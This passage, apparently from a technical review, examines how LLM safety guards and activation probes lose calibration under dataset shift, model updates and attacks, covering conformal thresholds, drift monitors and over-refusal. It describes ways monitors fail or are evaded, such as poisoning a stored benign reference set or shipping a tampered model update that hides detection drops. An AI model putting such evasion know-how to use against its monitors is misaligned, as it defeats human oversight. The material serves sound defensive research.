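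Calibration was much worse on jailbreak prompts. For the six guards that classify prompts, the average ECE was about 21% on the seven ordinary datasets and 51% on jailbreaks. The paper's own jailbreak average is 54.0%, but it appears to leave out WildGuard, which had the lowest jailbreak ECE of the six at 34.9%.

The error rates at the default cut-off also varied. Llama-Guard flagged 1.4% of the benign prompts in ToxicChat, which come from real chatbot users, but 15.2% of those in *XSTest*. It missed 17.0% of the harmful prompts in *XSTest* and 60.9% of those in WildGuardMix. Liu and colleagues do not report AUROC, so it's unclear how many of these errors a new threshold would fix.

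A temperature fitted on *XSTest* lowered Llama-Guard's average ECE on prompts from 28.5% to 26.3% but left Llama-Guard3's at 16.1%. Post-hoc correction worked better when the calibration data matched the test data. On WildGuardMix, the *XSTest* temperature lowered Llama-Guard's ECE from 28.6% to 26.0%, while a temperature fitted on 100 WildGuardMix prompts lowered it to 19.9%.

Contextual calibration pushes all of WildGuard's scores towards "unsafe", and it raised the average ECE from 14.4% to 24.1%. ECE fell from 6.3% to 0.1% on HarmBench, where every prompt is harmful, but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation dataset, where about two thirds of the prompts are safe.

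None of the three methods brought the six guards close to good calibration on jailbreak prompts. Their average ECE was 51% before calibration, 49% with temperature scaling, 44% with contextual calibration and 54% with batch calibration.

### A guard trained to output probabilities

In *ProbGuard*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a new guard instead of correcting an existing one. ProbGuard uses a model's first few tokens to estimate the probability that the finished reply will be unsafe. To make each training target, they stopped a model after 5 to 15 tokens, generated 16 different continuations, and calculated the fraction that a judge model labeled unsafe. ProbGuard's input is the prompt and the probabilities of the 50 most likely tokens at each step, so it doesn't need access to the protected model's activations.

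ProbGuard had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 2.5% on Qwen3-8B's replies to prompts from the PKU dataset, while the best of the 13 other methods had 9.8%. This version of ProbGuard was trained only on Qwen3-8B's outputs, but its ECE was also low on replies by Llama 3 8B (2.8%) and Gemma 2 9B (0.7%). According to the paper's abstract, ProbGuard was the best calibrated in all nine combinations of model and dataset. It had the best Brier score in all nine, but in one combination another method had a slightly lower ECE (9.4% against 9.9%).

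This is weaker evidence about unfamiliar prompts than it might seem. The test prompts are new but come from the same three sources as the training prompts. In addition, the ECE measures agreement with the judge model's estimates, which ProbGuard was trained to predict and the other methods were not. If the judge is wrong about some kind of reply, ProbGuard will learn the same mistake and the ECE won't reveal it.

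The attack results involve a larger change in prompts, because Huang and colleagues chose a threshold on PKU prompts and then tested six published attack methods on requests from two other datasets. The attacks succeeded against Qwen3-8B 46% of the time without a guard and 0.75% of the time with ProbGuard. But the paper doesn't report how many benign prompts ProbGuard would block at that threshold.

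### Leaving out a whole dataset

The usual way to test a classifier is five-fold cross-validation. The developer shuffles all the data, splits it into five parts, and tests on each part in turn after training on the other four. Fomin (2026) argues in *When Benchmarks Lie* that this overstates how well safety classifiers perform, because prompts from every dataset end up in both the training and test data. He compares cross-validation with leave-one-dataset-out testing, which trains the classifier on all the datasets except one and tests it on that one.

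Fomin compiled 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, made up of ordinary requests, harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as an email). A linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 under cross-validation and 0.912 on datasets left out of training. The drop was similar for Gemma-3-27B, at 8.0 points, and about twice as large for two small Qwen models, at 15.4 and 16.5 points.

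Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones, so a probe can easily learn shortcuts. For example, it could label every prompt in the email dataset correctly by recognising the layout of a company email, without learning anything about harm. A separate classifier identified a prompt's source dataset from the activations with 96.6% accuracy.

To look for shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into features that people can interpret. Let wⱼ be the weight the classifier gives to feature j, and let wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ be its weight when dataset i is left out. The feature's retention is

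rⱼ = minᵢ wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ

A retention near 1 means the feature matters about equally whichever dataset is missing. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 had a retention below 0.5, so they depended heavily on one dataset. However, removing these 14 features hardly changed the AUROC, and Fomin does not claim that they cause the gap. He also tried seven standard remedies, such as reweighting the datasets, and the best improved accuracy by only 0.7 points.

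The pooled AUROC of 0.912 probably reflects both poorer ranking by the probes and shifts in scores between datasets. A dataset with only one class has no AUROC of its own, so Fomin pools the scores from all the left-out datasets, each scored by a different probe. If one probe scores everything a bit higher than another, the pooled AUROC falls even if both rank their own prompts perfectly. Part of the drop from 0.996 could therefore come from these shifts, which a separate threshold for each dataset would fix.

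The threshold results show how much the operating point varies. With the threshold fixed at 0.5, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B flagged these shares of each left-out dataset:

| Left-out dataset | Contents | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Dolly | benign instructions | 0.4% |
| OpenOrca | benign instructions | 2.0% |
| 10k Prompts | benign, varied | 7.6% |
| Enron | benign emails | 17.4% |
| HarmBench | harmful requests | 42.8% |
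| AdvBench | harmful requests | 90.8% |
| InjecAgent | injections in tool outputs | 98.9% |

The probe's false-positive rate could be more than 40 times higher in an email assistant than the 0.4% measured on Dolly.

Six datasets contain both classes, which let us partly separate ranking errors from threshold errors. On SafeGuard, the AUROC was 0.994, and F1 was less than one point lower at a threshold of 0.5 than at the best threshold, so both the ranking and the threshold held. On Deepset, the best threshold was 0.01, and using 0.5 lowered F1 by 8 points, so a new threshold would have helped. On Jayavibhav, accuracy was 69.1%, against 94.5% for a probe trained on the same source. The best threshold was 0.73, but using 0.5 lowered F1 by less than one point, so most of the accuracy gap must come from ranking.

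Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.01 raises F1 by 17 points on BIPIA, a set of prompt injections, but it does so by flagging nearly every prompt, which would be useless in a real product. Because 95% of BIPIA's prompts are malicious, a classifier that flags everything gets an F1 of 0.98. The AUROC was only 0.655.

### What the probes learned

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found a steeper drop. They trained probes on seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, using one benign and one harmful dataset at a time. Accuracy was at least 98.8% on new prompts from the same datasets. On harmful prompts from two other datasets, the probes caught 0% to 43%.

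For Llama-3.1-8B, Wang and colleagues' probes caught 15% or 42% of AdvBench prompts, depending on the training set, while Fomin's caught 91%. The gap was smaller on HarmBench, where Wang and colleagues' probes caught 8% or 29% and Fomin's caught 43%. Wang and colleagues used much narrower training data than Fomin, which probably explains much of the difference.

Wang and colleagues report accuracy but not AUROC, but their figures show that a misplaced threshold was not the only problem. Some probes also scored benign prompts above harmful ones. If every harmful prompt scored above every benign one, any threshold would flag at least as large a share of the harmful prompts as of the benign ones. In nine of the 14 combinations of model and training set, however, the probe flagged a larger share of the benign Dolly prompts than of the harmful HarmBench prompts. One probe on Llama-3.1-70B flagged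 5.4% of Dolly and 0.5% of HarmBench.

Wang and colleagues tested what the probes had learned by replacing the harmful words in harmful prompts and keeping the grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts, but only 0% to 17% after another model rephrased them. The probes had evidently learned the phrasing of requests in the harmful datasets. On familiar data, a naive Bayes classifier that only counts words and short phrases was nearly as accurate as the probes.

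The models did much better than the probes when Wang and colleagues asked them whether a prompt was safe. Three models answered correctly for at least 96.5% of the prompts in each of four datasets. The models therefore had the information needed to classify the prompts, but the probes did not detect it.

### Asking the model to classify first

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, extract more of that information by following the user's prompt with a short instruction to classify the input as malicious or benign. The probe reads the activations at the end of this instruction, and the system then discards the instruction so it doesn't affect the reply.

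They tested this on 13 datasets, leaving out one at a time. They also tried a version of the instruction that used the meaningless labels "A" and "B". The table gives the change in average AUROC, in points, and the average share of harmful prompts caught at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Added instruction | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-12B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – / 30.9% | – / 17.8% | – / 30.2% |
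| Classify as "A" or "B" | +3.6 / 22.5% | +2.7 / 35.3% | +1.2 / 34.4% |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.8 / 50.5% | +3.2 / 42.0% | +0.6 / 34.7% |

The two instructions improved AUROC about equally, but for Llama they had very different effects on detection at a strict threshold. The meaningless labels raised Llama's AUROC by 3.6 points but lowered its detection at that threshold by 8.4 points. A developer who chose between the instructions by AUROC alone could easily have picked the wrong one.

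David and Fomin describe the gain as a ranking improvement, "not recalibration". It therefore addresses errors that a new threshold can't, but the developer still has to decide where to put the threshold. The detection rates are for a threshold that gives exactly 1% false positives on the test data, which a frozen threshold generally would not do. Detection is also still low on some datasets. With the better instruction, the Gemma probe caught 84% of AdvBench prompts but only 3.8% of those in Mosscap, a set of attempts to extract a password.

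### Harmless prompts that look harmful

Benign prompts can also be unfamiliar, which leads to over-refusal. Wang and colleagues' probes flagged between 40% and 80% of the safe prompts in *XSTest*, such as the question about killing a Python process, but only 5% to 21% of those in Dolly, which don't share the vocabulary of harmful requests.

The wording of a guard's instructions can cause the same problem. Fomin also used Llama-3.1-8B itself as a judge, with four different instructions. When instructed to act as a security analyst, the model caught 93% of prompt injections, but it also flagged 41% of the harmless OpenOrca prompts and 91% of the harmless emails in BIPIA. With the other three instructions, it flagged at most 3.5% of benign prompts overall and caught 11% to 46% of the injections.

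When Fomin raised his probe's threshold from 0.5 to 0.9, the false-positive rate on benign datasets fell from 6.8% to 3.7%. Detection also fell, from 71% to 60% for jailbreaks and from 70% to 65% for plainly harmful requests.

### Checking RISA's bound

Nominally, at most 3.95% of benign prompts should reach RISA's refusal threshold. On the 100 benign *XSTest* prompts, RISA wrongly enforced refusals on 12 of Llama-3.2-3B's answers.

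If the true rate were exactly 3.95%, the chance of 12 or more would be about 1 in 1,700. But the bound is an average over possible calibration sets. In the one that Chang and colleagues used, the threshold sits just above the third-highest of 75 benign scores. Now rank the 75 old scores and the 100 new ones together. At least 12 new scores are above the threshold exactly when at most two of the top 14 scores come from the calibration set. If all 175 prompts are exchangeable and no scores tie, the probability of this is

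Σⱼ₌₀² C(75, j) × C(100, 14 − j) / C(175, 14) ≈ 2.1%

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. So 12 is surprising but not impossible. It is also the worst case among six combinations of model and benign dataset, judging by the rise in over-refusal, and the worst of six results will often look surprising by itself.

RISA's hand-written rules account for about five of the 12 enforced refusals, and no threshold below 0.95 would have prevented those five. The probe accounts for the other seven or so. By the same calculation, the probability of seven or more among the remaining 95 prompts is about 16%, so chance could easily explain them. However, the count leaves out four prompts that the model had already refused, since RISA had nothing to enforce there. If all four also scored above the threshold, the probability falls to about 3%.

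RISA's distance gate provides separate evidence that the prompts had shifted. It should exclude about 1% of familiar prompts, but it excluded 4% to 9% of these. They were designed to resemble harmful prompts, so they could easily score higher than typical benign ones. On OR-Bench's benign prompts, however, the same model's over-refusal rose by only about four percentage points, close to the nominal rate.

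The excess therefore seems to come from the rules, the small calibration set and some shift, but 100 prompts are too few to tell how much each contributed. A larger calibration set would make the check more informative. With about 1,000 benign calibration prompts and the same nominal rate, the probability of 12 refusals in 100 would be roughly one in a thousand under exchangeability, so luck would be a poor explanation.

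### Guarantees on unseen attack strategies

Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Conf-Guard*, extend conformal thresholds to whole conversations, in which an attacker may work towards a harmful request over several turns. A guard scores the conversation at each turn, and the system ends it when the refusal score reaches a threshold. (The paper's own score runs the other way, with low values for attacks.)

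The calibration set consists of n malicious conversations, each with a label for the turn at which the model first gives an unsafe reply. For a target γ, the developer picks the highest threshold that stops at least

⌈(n + 1)γ⌉

of them before the user sees an unsafe reply. With 60 conversations and a target of 90%, that means 55 of the 60. If a new malicious conversation is exchangeable with the old ones, the system stops it in time with probability at least γ. The guarantee therefore limits under-refusal but says nothing about benign conversations.

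Turns within a conversation don't have to be exchangeable, so an attacker can respond to what the chatbot says. But the conversations themselves have to come from the same process as the calibration set. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a developer who hires testers at random from a fixed pool and later faces attackers from the same pool. Real attackers are unlikely to match that pool for long.

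Zhang and colleagues tested 78 combinations of dataset, guard and setting, and found no violations of the guarantee when calibration and test conversations came from the same source. When they calibrated on some of their 13 synthetic attack strategies and tested on others, the guarantee held in "most but not all cases". That is encouraging about the scores, but it means that performance on unfamiliar strategies is not actually guaranteed.

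A new attack strategy can push the share of attacks a guard stops below the promised level. Suppose a guard stops 90% of attacks that use known strategies but only 50% of attacks that use a new one. If the new strategy makes up a fifth of all attacks, the overall rate is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%. To get back to 90%, the developer would have to lower the threshold, which would end more benign conversations.

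The best version of Conf-Guard missed a larger share of attacks when humans wrote the prompts, even with a separate threshold for each dataset. With each threshold set to end 5% of benign conversations, it let through 3.8% and 10.1% of attacks in two synthetic datasets, and 19.8% in a dataset where human testers wrote the attack prompts. The benign conversations in that dataset also came from a different source, so the attacks may not explain the whole difference. But because each dataset had its own threshold, the gap reflects how well the scores separated attacks from benign conversations.

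### Noticing a new source of attacks

Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, use conformal methods to test whether a stream of attack prompts still comes from one of the known sources. They define a "source" as an attack method applied to a particular model.

For each known source k, they measure how far a new prompt's activations x are from the typical activations for that source. Call this distance Sₖ(x). They compare it with the distances of nₖ calibration prompts from the same source:

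pₖ(x) = (1 + number of calibration prompts at least as far away) / (nₖ + 1)

A small pₖ means that the prompt is unlike those from source k. With 99 calibration prompts, a new prompt that is farther away than all of them gets 0.01. One such prompt could be chance, so their detector, Persist-3, averages −log pₖ over the last ten prompts for each known source. It raises an alarm if the lowest of these averages stays above a threshold for three steps in a row. It uses the lowest average because a switch from one known attack to another should not cause an alarm.

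Qian and colleagues tested eleven attack methods on four models, treating one method at a time as unseen. Persist-3 detected the new source in 46% of streams, while an alternative that accumulates evidence over the whole stream detected it in 65%. Neither raised an alarm in any of the 1,835 streams from a single known source.

Persist-3 detected a new source less often the closer it was to its nearest known source, with a correlation of 0.98 between separation and detection across the eleven methods. A miss is harmless if the existing guard handles the new attack as well as it handles the similar old one. But the guard may still score two attacks differently even when their activations are close.

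Qian and colleagues then added the detectors to existing guards and replayed stored prompts. After an alarm, the system sends every later prompt in the stream for stricter review. On its own, Prompt Guard 2, a small guard model from Meta, blocked 30% of the attacks that had originally succeeded. That rose to 37% with Persist-3 and 40% with the cumulative detector, assuming the stricter review always prevents the harmful reply.

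These streams contained only attack prompts, so the zero false alarms were measured on known attacks, not on ordinary users' prompts. In a real service, benign prompts far outnumber attacks, and the operator would first have to separate the two, normally with the same guard that may be failing on the new attacks.

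## Can a deployer notice drift and recalibrate in time?

An operator can replace a correction that no longer holds, but only after noticing the problem and finding trustworthy data to refit it on. Both are easier when the model behind a probe has been replaced than when users have started sending different prompts.

### A new model behind an old probe

A probe reads the activations of one model, and operators change their models often. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two models, froze the probes, and updated the models in up to 12 ways. Quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits, lowered a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of tests. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of tests, depending on the method. Probes that separate *XSTest*'s safe prompts from its unsafe ones held up best, with a drop that large in 7.9% of tests across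 all updates.

A probe can pass this test and still cause far too many refusals, so Shire and Kim measured the operating point. They trained linear probes on open models with up to nine billion parameters and set each threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts. They then replaced each model with a public successor without changing the probe or threshold. They tested 16 updates, two of them also on a second dataset, for a total of 18 cases.

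The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 cases and fell by more than half in one. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, and Duan's criteria flagged none of the 18. The table shows five of them.

| Update | False-positive rate, new ÷ old | Harmful prompts flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to first fine-tuned version | 5.9 | 71.0% → 89.8% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
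| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini | 1.2 | 73.2% → 74.1% | 0.978 → 0.977 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

The first row shows the rise from 1.01% to 15.12% mentioned earlier. The ratio of 17.4 is an average over 1,000 random splits of the benign prompts, so it differs slightly from the ratio of those two figures. After the same update, a probe at a middle layer flagged 48% of the safe prompts in *XSTest*, up from 5.3%.

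The last row shows a more dangerous failure. Detection fell by half while false positives almost disappeared, so users would have had less to complain about. This was the only such case, so it can't show how common these failures are.

Eight of the first nine cases failed, and most of those updates turned a base model into one that follows instructions. Only three of the other nine failed, and these were mostly new versions or further training of instruct models. Smaller updates may be safer. Consistent with this, the false-positive rate changed by less than a quarter in the four latest training steps that Shire and Kim tested. But comparing the two groups can't establish that update size explains the difference, because they also differ in how the models received the prompts.

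### Estimating the new false-positive rate

Most of the change comes down to the mean and standard deviation of the benign prompts' scores. Suppose an update changes the mean from μ₀ to μ₁ and the standard deviation from σ₀ to σ₁. Shire and Kim's two-moment model moves each old score x to

x̃ = μ₁ + (x − μ₀)·σ₁/σ₀

and counts how many of the moved scores reach the old threshold.

In the earlier example, benign scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If the mean rises to 0.5 and the standard deviation to 1.2, the same threshold flags 6.4%. The higher mean alone would give 3.4%, so the wider spread matters almost as much.

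Shire and Kim registered their predictions for the second group of updates before scoring it. Across 63 tests at several layers, their method's estimates were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in 90.5% of cases, but in many of those tests the rate had hardly changed. In the 22 tests where the rate did change, 77.3% of the estimates were that close, compared with 40.9% for a version that used only the mean. The method can explain a change but can't forecast it, because it needs scores from the updated model.

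An operator can turn the same two numbers into an alarm. Run the stored benign prompts through the new model, find the new mean and standard deviation, and compute

G = [1 − Φ((t − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((t − μ₀)/σ₀)]

where t is the threshold and Φ is the normal distribution function. In the example above, G is about 6.4. The alarm goes off if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5. This check needs no new labels, since the operator already knows that the stored prompts are benign.

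Shire and Kim tried it in 156 tests covering many layers of the first group of models. It flagged 91.8% of the tests in which the false-positive rate had doubled or halved and cleared 89.8% of the others. A rule based on AUROC flagged 1.9% of the failures.

Counting how many stored prompts reach the old threshold worked about as well, flagging 93.6% of the failures and clearing 88.6% of the rest. An operator with 1,000 stored prompts can therefore skip the formula. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, which checks for any change in the scores, did worse because it cleared only 54.3% of the harmless changes, though it flagged 96.6% of the failures.

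### Resetting the threshold

To recalibrate, the operator scores the stored benign prompts with the new model and picks the threshold that flags 1% of them. In all nine cases in the first group, this brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.98% and 1.02%. An operator who controls the release can do this before any user reaches the new model.

But the reset uses only benign prompts, so it doesn't show how many harmful ones the probe now catches. After the reset, detection in these nine cases ranged from 35.1% to 72.1%. The lowest figure was for the Mistral update in the table's first row, where detection had been 39.6% before the update and 79.1% after it with the old threshold. In most of the other cases, detection stayed close to its earlier level or rose.

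The stored prompts also have to resemble real traffic. When Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds using curated instructions, their detectors flagged too many real users' prompts. Resetting the thresholds on real prompts brought the share flagged close to the 5% target. But it also lowered average detection across twelve attack families from 76.5% to 40.3% for a linear probe on the model Vicuna. Much of the earlier detection had evidently come from flagging too many prompts of all kinds. On Llama 3, another detector caught only 0.2% of one attack family after the reset.

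Duan proposes a different repair, which learns to translate the new model's activations back into the old model's. Judged by AUROC, it fixed all 111 degraded probes Duan tested. When Shire and Kim applied it to their own probes, it often left the false-positive rate wrong by more than a factor of 1.5. One way of fitting the translation produced errors this large in all nine of the first cases, and another did so in six of the nine. An operator who uses this repair still has to measure the false-positive rate afterwards.

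An operator without a trusted set of benign prompts might set the new threshold on live traffic so that it flags the same share of all prompts as before. Shire and Kim found that this works while the share of harmful prompts stays at 1%. If the share rises to 5%, the probe catches only 21% to 32% of the harmful prompts, and at 25% it catches 4% to 7%. The threshold rises during an attack because harmful prompts take up most of the fixed quota of flags.

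### When someone tampers with the reference

A 1% threshold fitted on 1,000 prompts depends on roughly the ten highest scores, so a few bad entries can have a large effect. Shire and Kim tested an attacker who can write to the stored set. By controlling ten of 1,000 prompts (1%), the attacker reduced the probe's detection rate after the reset to between 0.6% and 1.7% in all nine cases. In four cases, five prompts were enough to lower detection by at least ten percentage points.

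The damage would be easy to miss because the poisoned threshold ends up above practically every benign score, so false positives almost vanish and the repair looks successful. Repairing the activations was much less vulnerable to this tampering because it fits a translation using the whole set rather than relying on a handful of extreme scores. The false-positive rate after that repair changed by a factor of two or more in only five of 162 tests.

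An attacker who produces the update can be even harder to notice. Shire and Kim targeted three categories of harm. In one of them, such an attacker lowered detection by ten points or more in three of five attempts, and neither AUROC nor the check on benign scores revealed the drop. A check on 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts per category did flag these cases. Shire and Kim designed that check after seeing the attack, and no attacker tried to evade it, but the result is a good reason to keep a private set of harmful prompts as well as a benign one.

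### Watching live scores

When the traffic changes, the operator can compare recent scores with older ones. Jun Wen Leong tests this in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* with a KS test on a sliding window. Write F(s) for the share of scores at or below s. The test computes

D = maxₛ |F_recent(s) − F_reference(s)|

over the latest 100 or 200 scores and a frozen reference of the same size. If 95% of the reference scores are at or below 0.5 but only 60% of the recent ones are, D is at least 0.35. To set the alarm level, Leong ran the test on 50 streams with no shift, recorded the highest D in each, and took the 97th percentile.

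The main experiment combined four safety classifiers with five kinds of shift, such as paraphrases and mixed languages, in 800 runs. Each run had 500 benign prompts followed by 300 shifted ones. In 86.8% of runs, the alarm went off after the shift began and a matching stream with no shift did not set it off. With a window of 100, the alarm took 39.7 prompts on average. Every shifted stream eventually set off the alarm, but in the other 13.2% of runs it went off before the shift began, or the unshifted stream set it off too.

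The reaction speed depended on both the classifier and the shift. Llama Guard 3 needed 70 prompts on average to react to paraphrases and 28 for attack suffixes. A classifier based on the smaller model DeBERTa needed 28 for paraphrases and 37 for suffixes.

These results concern changes in the distribution of scores, which can occur without a loss of accuracy. The shifted prompts were mostly harmful and the reference prompts were benign, so a perfect guard would have set off the alarm by giving the harmful prompts high scores. A monitor can also stay silent when a classifier makes errors. Leong also streamed 22 attack prompts that the DeBERTa classifier had mistaken for safe ones. The classifier's monitor missed them in 38 of 40 runs because most of the wrong scores looked like those of ordinary benign prompts. Another classifier often scored the same prompts as harmful.

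The runs also made detection easier because every prompt after the shift was new. If new prompts make up only a share ε of the traffic, F(s) can't change by more than ε at any score. A tenfold rise in harmful prompts, from 0.1% to 1%, therefore changes the underlying D by less than 0.01, far too little to detect in a window of 100. In Leong's simulation, new prompts had to reach about 20% of traffic before the KS test detected the shift at least 80% of the time.

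Another method, CUSUM, adds up small deviations over time. In the same simulation, it detected a share of 4% after about 930 prompts. But on a mixture of ordinary traffic, its false-alarm rate rose to 100% in one run and barely changed in another, and Leong could not reconcile the two results.

### False alarms on ordinary traffic

Real users send code, stories and long conversations, and each kind of prompt has its own typical scores. Leong built a benign mixture of such prompts and ran the KS test with thresholds calibrated on more uniform ones. The false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating the test on a representative sample of the mixture lowered the rate to 2.6%. Creative writing caused most of the false alarms. The DeBERTa classifier scored 62% of the creative prompts as unsafe, and even after Leong removed those, the test still flagged the rest as unusual.

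In the main experiment, between 2% and 9.5% of the unshifted 500-prompt streams set off an alarm, depending on the classifier. A service with a million prompts a day receives 2,000 stretches of that length, so the same rates would mean roughly 40 to 190 false alarms daily. An operator would have to raise the alarm threshold a good deal, which slows detection.

### When the weights stop doing anything

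After an alarm, Leong's system tries to correct itself with weighted conformal prediction. This method returns a set of labels for each prompt, and the system abstains unless the set contains exactly one. Coverage, the share of prompts whose set contains the correct label, is meant to be 90%.

For three of the four classifiers, the correction failed without an error message. The discriminator, the second classifier that estimates the weights, compared prompts by their embeddings, which are lists of 768 to 4,096 numbers taken from inside the safety classifier. With so many numbers and only a few hundred prompts, it separated the two groups perfectly and therefore gave every calibration prompt the lowest weight Leong allowed, 0.1. Equal weights have no effect, so the system kept nearly the same threshold.

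The usual diagnostic would not have revealed this. The effective sample size is

(Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ²

and with 300 equal weights it is 300, the best possible value. An operator who knew only that low values are a bad sign would have been reassured.

For one of the three classifiers, Leong randomly split unshifted prompts into "old" and "new" to check whether the discriminator needed a real shift to tell them apart. It separated them with 94% accuracy on the data it was fitted to, but did no better than chance on held-out prompts. Much of the separation was therefore due to overfitting.

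On jailbreak prompts from public collections, compressing the embeddings to 32 dimensions raised coverage from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard 3 and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma, a Google guard model. ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again at 64 dimensions, and both models' weights collapsed at 128. Leong measured this improvement for only two of the three classifiers and one kind of shift.

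The coverage figures also need some caution. All the calibration prompts were benign and all the new ones were labelled harmful. The labels therefore changed along with the prompts, which violates an assumption of the theory behind the weights. A system can also raise its coverage by abstaining more often, and Leong did not measure how often the tested system abstained.

### A threshold that updates itself

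Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, take a different approach that doesn't require anyone to detect or model the shift. Their method adjusts the error level after each labelled example. Applied to over-refusal, it works as follows. Let α be the target false-positive rate, and let αₜ be the rate that the system uses to choose its threshold for benign prompt number t, from the ranks of stored benign scores. Once the label arrives, set errₜ to 1 if the system wrongly refused the prompt and to 0 if it answered. Then

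αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

where γ is the step size.

With a target of 5% and γ = 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès use, a wrongful refusal lowers αₜ by 0.00475, which raises the threshold. A correct answer raises αₜ by 0.00025. Nineteen correct answers cancel one wrongful refusal, so αₜ stays level when exactly one benign prompt in 20 is refused.

The guarantee follows from adding up these steps. After T prompts,

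αₜ₌T₊₁ = α₁ + γ·Σ(α − errₜ)

This value can't drift far. If αₜ falls below 0 the system refuses nothing, so no more errors occur and αₜ rises again. If it goes above 1 the system refuses everything, and αₜ falls. It therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ, and rearranging the sum gives

|average of errₜ − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

This limit holds for any sequence of prompts, wherever they come from, but it takes many labelled prompts to become useful. If α₁ is also 5%, the limit is about 191/T. It still allows a gap of 19 percentage points after 1,000 labelled prompts, and falls to one point only after about 19,100. With a step size of 0.05, it falls to one point after 2,000, but a single wrongful refusal then moves αₜ from 5% to 0.25%, and the threshold swings widely.

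The limit also applies only to the long-run average. Assuming equal traffic each day, a system that refused no benign prompts for 19 days and all of them on the twentieth would meet a 5% target. Gibbs and Candès show that the error rate stays near its target at most times if the shift is small, but this result doesn't cover sudden changes.

The method can recover quickly if labels arrive quickly. Suppose a change triples the false-positive rate from 5% to 15%, and the actual rate stays at three times αₜ as αₜ adjusts. With γ = 0.005, the excess over 5% halves, on average, about every 46 labelled benign prompts. If the labels take a week to arrive, the system keeps refusing 15% of benign prompts for that week.

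Late labels can also make the method overcorrect, because the system makes several predictions before an update takes effect (*Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization*, 2026). If reports of eleven wrongful refusals arrived together, αₜ would drop from 5% to below zero, and the system would stop refusing anything. Returning to 5% would take about 200 correct answers. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) extends the long-run guarantee to labels that arrive within a fixed maximum delay, even if errors are reported sooner than correct decisions, but the limit becomes looser as the maximum delay grows.

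### Who reports a harmful answer?

Gibbs and Candès tested their method on stock prices and election counts, where the true values soon become public. Deployers get no comparable feedback on refusal decisions. A user whose harmless question was refused may complain, but someone who received harmful instructions has no reason to report the mistake.

Suppose an operator uses the update rule to keep under-refusal (answering harmful requests) to at most 0.1% of all prompts. One prompt in 200 is harmful, and one under-refusal in ten is reported. If the operator counts every unreported answer as correct, the measured error rate can't exceed 0.05% of prompts, even if the system answers every harmful request. Because that rate is below the target, the rule keeps loosening the threshold until the system refuses nothing.

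*Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) notes that existing online conformal methods typically assume the true label arrives at every step. *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2024) allows for missing labels, but assumes the label appears whenever the prediction set contains it. In document search, for example, users can point out the right document only if it is among the results. That assumption doesn't hold for harmful answers that nobody reports.

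*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the system never learns whether its decisions were right, so it sends a random sample of prompts to a human or a stronger model for labelling. Because the sample is random, it gives an unbiased estimate of how every possible threshold would have performed, including on prompts that would have been wrongly accepted without anyone noticing. The share of prompts to label is T^(−1/3), where T is the total number of prompts, or about 5% for 8,000 prompts and 1% for a million.

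They tested this on safety prompts with 14 possible labels, one for safe prompts and 13 for kinds of risk. Adaptive conformal inference, which received the correct label for every prompt, could reach similar coverage with smaller sets of predicted labels, but the gap was fairly small considering that the new method received only about 5% of the correct labels. The new method's guarantee is weak for short streams. With 32 candidate thresholds, expected coverage could fall about 25 percentage points below the chosen level over 6,400 prompts, but only about five points over a million.

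Random labelling requires many labels when harmful prompts are rare. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, 5,000 random labels turn up about five harmful prompts, which is too few to tell a detection rate of 75% from one of 35%. Estimating a rate of 75% to within ten points takes about 72 harmful prompts, or about 72,000 labels. The traffic may change again before reviewers finish labelling that many. A stronger model could label them faster, but any harmful prompt it also mistakes for a safe one would go into the calibration data as benign.

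Skalse and colleagues also assume that the stream of prompts is fixed in advance. An attacker may know the classifier and the algorithm when preparing the stream, but can't revise later prompts after seeing which earlier ones got through.

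## Why do adaptive attackers change the problem?

A calibration guarantee limits the average error over a stream of prompts. Unlike ordinary users, an attacker looks for prompts on which the system errs. A guard that misses only 5% of harmful prompts on average can therefore fail on every request an attacker cares about.

### Average case and worst case

Let r be a harmful request and A(r) the set of all prompts that ask for it, in any wording. The guard misses a prompt x if the score s(x) is below the threshold t. If the prompts come from a fixed distribution,

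average-case miss rate = P(s(x) < t)

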